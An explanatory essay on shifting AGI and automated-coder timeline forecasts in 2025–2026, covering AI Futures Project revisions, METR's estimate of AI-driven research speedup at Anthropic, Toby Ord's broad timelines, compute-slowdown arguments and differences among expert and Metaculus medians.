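AI Futures Project moved its forecasts later during 2025. The model behind *AI 2027* had put a superhuman coder, a slightly stronger milestone than the Automated Coder, in 2027 or 2028. The December model moved the forecast for full coding automation about three to five years later. The group attributed this mainly to better modeling of how AI speeds up research before coding is fully automated, and less to new evidence about AI progress.

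In 2026 the dates moved earlier again.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Late 2029 | 2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives several reasons for the April change. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of how long METR's time horizon takes to double from 5.5 months to four, which on its own shortens the remaining wait by about a quarter. He also reduced the horizon he thought an Automated Coder needed from three years to one, because a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had impressed him. This removed 1.6 doublings, or about six months.

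The group also checks its scenario against events. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had been about 65% as fast as in the scenario, and they later raised the estimate to about 75%. At 65%, the step from automated coding to superintelligence would last from late 2027 to mid-2029, without accounting for slower growth in compute and staff.

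### The November 2026 update

The largest change came after METR reported on AI research at Anthropic. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives METR's main estimate that by October 2026 the company was improving its models at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought the speedup could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. On Anthropic's own benchmark index, the speedup since October 2025 was 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

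Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, took this to mean that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast, five months ahead of *AI 2027*. All of them now think a Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows development much. They put the chance of a Top-Expert-Dominating AI before 2028 at 35% to 65%. Less than three months earlier, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given the Superhuman AI Researcher an even chance of arriving before 2029.

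Extending the recent rate of progress with no further acceleration gives July or September 2027. Extrapolating from employees' reports of how much AI helps them gives mid-2028. The earliest date, February 2027, comes from running the existing model many times and keeping only the runs in which AI had sped up progress 1.7-fold by November 2026.

That last method deserves the least trust. Even with Kokotajlo's settings, the model's probability of so large a speedup by then was less than 4%. An observation that unlikely may mean the model is wrong, and if it is, the few runs that match will share the fault. Lifland and colleagues looked for a fault but reached no strong conclusion. The filtered forecast also moved later when they required the runs to match a smaller speedup in May 2026.

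According to Infobae, METR warned that the index may exaggerate real improvement because it measures easily checked tasks. METR also warned that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would inflate the comparison. However, automating more research tasks could speed up progress further.

Forecasters disagreed about how surprising the result was. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), Mowshowitz changed his views only slightly, because AI companies had been describing such a speedup for months. He notes that AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times that year. The same evidence can shift one forecast by a year or more and barely affect another.

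### Toby Ord's broad timelines

The philosopher Toby Ord argues that forecasters should spread their probability over many years rather than hold short or long timelines, because well-informed people still disagree and many of them give wide ranges themselves. In 2026 he gave a median of 2038, with an 80% chance that the wait lasts between three and 100 years. His forecast is for AI that could take over the world if its goals were wrong and that doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress.

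Ord bases this distribution on judgement rather than a model of research or compute, but its late tail closely resembles that of a model of a search at an unknown rate. With a median of 12 years, that model gives a 10% chance of waiting more than 108 years. Some forecasters who follow trends also have similar late tails. The table shows the ratio of the wait each forecaster gives a 10% chance of exceeding to their median wait.

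| Forecast or model | Ratio of the long wait to the median |
|---|---|
| Noisy trend with a known threshold | 1.8 |
| Kokotajlo, Automated Coder, August 2026 | 2.9 |
| One discovery at a known rate | 3.3 |
| Ord, transformative AI, 2026 | 8 |
| One discovery at an unknown rate | 9 |
| Halstead, Automated Coder, August 2026 | 10 |
| Lifland, Automated Coder, August 2026 | 13 |

Lifland's median was January 2030, but he left a 10% chance that the Automated Coder would come after October 2070. A noisy trend with a known threshold could not produce such a long tail. He adjusts the model's output for limitations that nobody has noticed and for the possibility that data will run short. Halstead also thought the model too confident, and lowered its 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 to 60%. Both in effect use the trend but allow some chance that it is the wrong guide. Kokotajlo adjusted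 much less, although in AI Futures Project's December forecast he had named continual learning and data efficiency as the two most plausible limitations of current methods.

### If compute growth slows around 2030

A long tail can also come from a slowdown in the trend itself. Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI on the forum LessWrong, is one of several people who argue that the yearly chance of AGI will peak before about 2030 and then drop, because spending on compute can't keep growing at its present pace. If spending on the largest training run grew 2.5-fold a year from $1 billion, for instance, it would reach about $100 billion in five years and almost $10 trillion, or a tenth of the world's annual output, in ten.

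A forecaster might give each further order of magnitude of training compute a 10% chance of being the one that suffices for AGI. If compute grew 4.1-fold a year, developers would cover about 2.5 orders of magnitude in the four years from 2027 through 2030, for a 25% chance of AGI. Suppose compute then grew only as fast as its price fell, at 1.33-fold a year. Developers would cover another 1.2 orders of magnitude over the next ten years, adding 12%, or about half the probability of the first four years.

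Better methods would make the drop smaller. If they kept making training three times as efficient each year, effective compute would grow 12-fold a year before the slowdown and fourfold after it, so the yearly chance would fall by a little less than half. But methods may improve more slowly without growing compute, since researchers need compute for experiments and some methods become more valuable at scale.

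AI Futures Project includes a slowdown in compute and labour growth in its models, citing limits on chip production, investment, energy and recruitment. The group told readers in a reply that this slowdown extends the late end of its forecast. In most of its simulations, though, most progress towards AGI comes from software, so AI that speeds up software research could offset the slower growth in compute. METR's finding that compute did not cause Anthropic's acceleration is some evidence for this.

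A slowdown could also come early if investors lost confidence. In the discussion on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander guessed that this would delay AGI by only a year or two, because Google or another rich company would buy its failed rivals' data centres cheaply and carry on. A reader replied that nobody would then pay for new chip factories, so the amount of compute added each year would stop growing. The company that bought the data centres would have a large stock of chips, but a forecast based on a trend depends on that stock continuing to multiply.

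Once compute growth slows, AGI depends much more on discovery. Someone who accepts Nesov's argument can base her forecast on the compute trend until about 2030, and after that treat AGI as a discovery that arrives at an uncertain rate. If 2031 comes without AGI, she should expect a much longer remaining wait than she did in 2026.

### Why the medians are so far apart

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how accurately people predict events, surveyed a panel of experts in April and May 2026. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reports the experts' views and those of superforecasters, people with unusually good records on other questions. Metaculus, a website that combines its users' predictions, has separate questions on "weakly general AI" and the "first general AI system", which must pass a harder set of tests. The table gives the site's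 figures from July 2026.

| Forecast | Event | Condition | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | No substantial deliberate slowdown | 2027 |
| Metaculus | Weakly general AI | None | August 2028 |
| Lifland, August 2026 | Automated Coder | Fastest technically feasible pace | January 2030 |
| Metaculus | First general AI system | None | October 2032 |
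| Ord, 2026 | AI that could take over and doubles the rate of scientific progress | None | 2038 |
| Superforecasters | AI better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | It arrives before 2100 | 2047 |
| Expert panel | The same | The same | 2050 |

The dates in the last column aren't directly comparable because they are for different milestones and assume different conditions. An AI could replace every researcher at an AI company before it was better than most lawyers or doctors at their jobs. The AI Futures Project's dates assume no deliberate slowdown, so they are earlier than they would be if the forecast allowed for one. The expert panel's date assumes AGI arrives before 2100. The panel gave that an 80% chance, so its median of 2050 implies about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050 overall.

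A 2023 survey of AI academics, which AI Futures Project cites, gave a median forecast for AGI of 2047 or 2116, depending on how it defined the term. This 69-year gap suggests that many respondents had not thought the question through, so their medians are weak evidence of which model of progress they had in mind.

The effect of the model is clearest when the same forecasters use two different models. Davidson gave AGI a 20% chance by 2100 in his discovery-based report and an even chance by the early 2040s in his compute-based model. The AI Futures Project moved its dates by three to five years in 2025, mostly because it changed how it modelled automation. By comparison, Kokotajlo's and Lifland's dates differed by about two years in August 2026 when they put their own estimates into the same model.

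It is less clear how much of the gap between 2027 and 2050 comes from the choice of model. The expert panel did not publish one shared method, and its members may be less impressed by recent progress. But for AI Futures Project, the most important evidence of the year was that Anthropic's models were improving faster on coding benchmarks, and a forecaster who thought AI lacked a component would have little reason to move her date much in response.

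### What the revisions suggest

If AI were following a trend that forecasters understood well, their predicted dates would stay about the same from year to year. If it were waiting for a discovery at an unknown rate, each year without the discovery would push the predicted date back by about two years, one for the year that had passed and one because the problem looked harder. Kokotajlo's date for the Automated Coder came about two years closer between December 2025 and August 2026. That fits a trend steeper than he had estimated, although part of the shift came from lowering the threshold.

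Other revisions are harder to interpret. In 2022, Cotra moved her median from about 2050 to 2040, but said this was mostly the result of thinking and talking about the question, not of events. In December 2025, AI Futures Project cited a combined forecast from two prediction sites, Metaculus and Manifold, that gave even odds by 2030. The two Metaculus dates from July 2026 fall on either side of 2030, so they show no clear movement. The Metaculus figures and the expert survey came before METR's report. Davidson has moved a long way from the assumptions of his 2021 report. Lifland and colleagues cite a simple model of his that gives superintelligence in about a year if AI can keep accelerating its own software research without more compute.

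A steeper trend doesn't rule out a missing component. The transformer and reasoning models were both discoveries that changed the trends forecasters now extrapolate. Most of the evidence behind the 2026 revisions also comes from programming and other work that a computer can check. If systems built with current methods can't learn on the job, for example, an Automated Coder might arrive on schedule, but a Top-Expert-Dominating AI, which needs that ability, might not follow within the year or two that the most aggressive forecasts allow.
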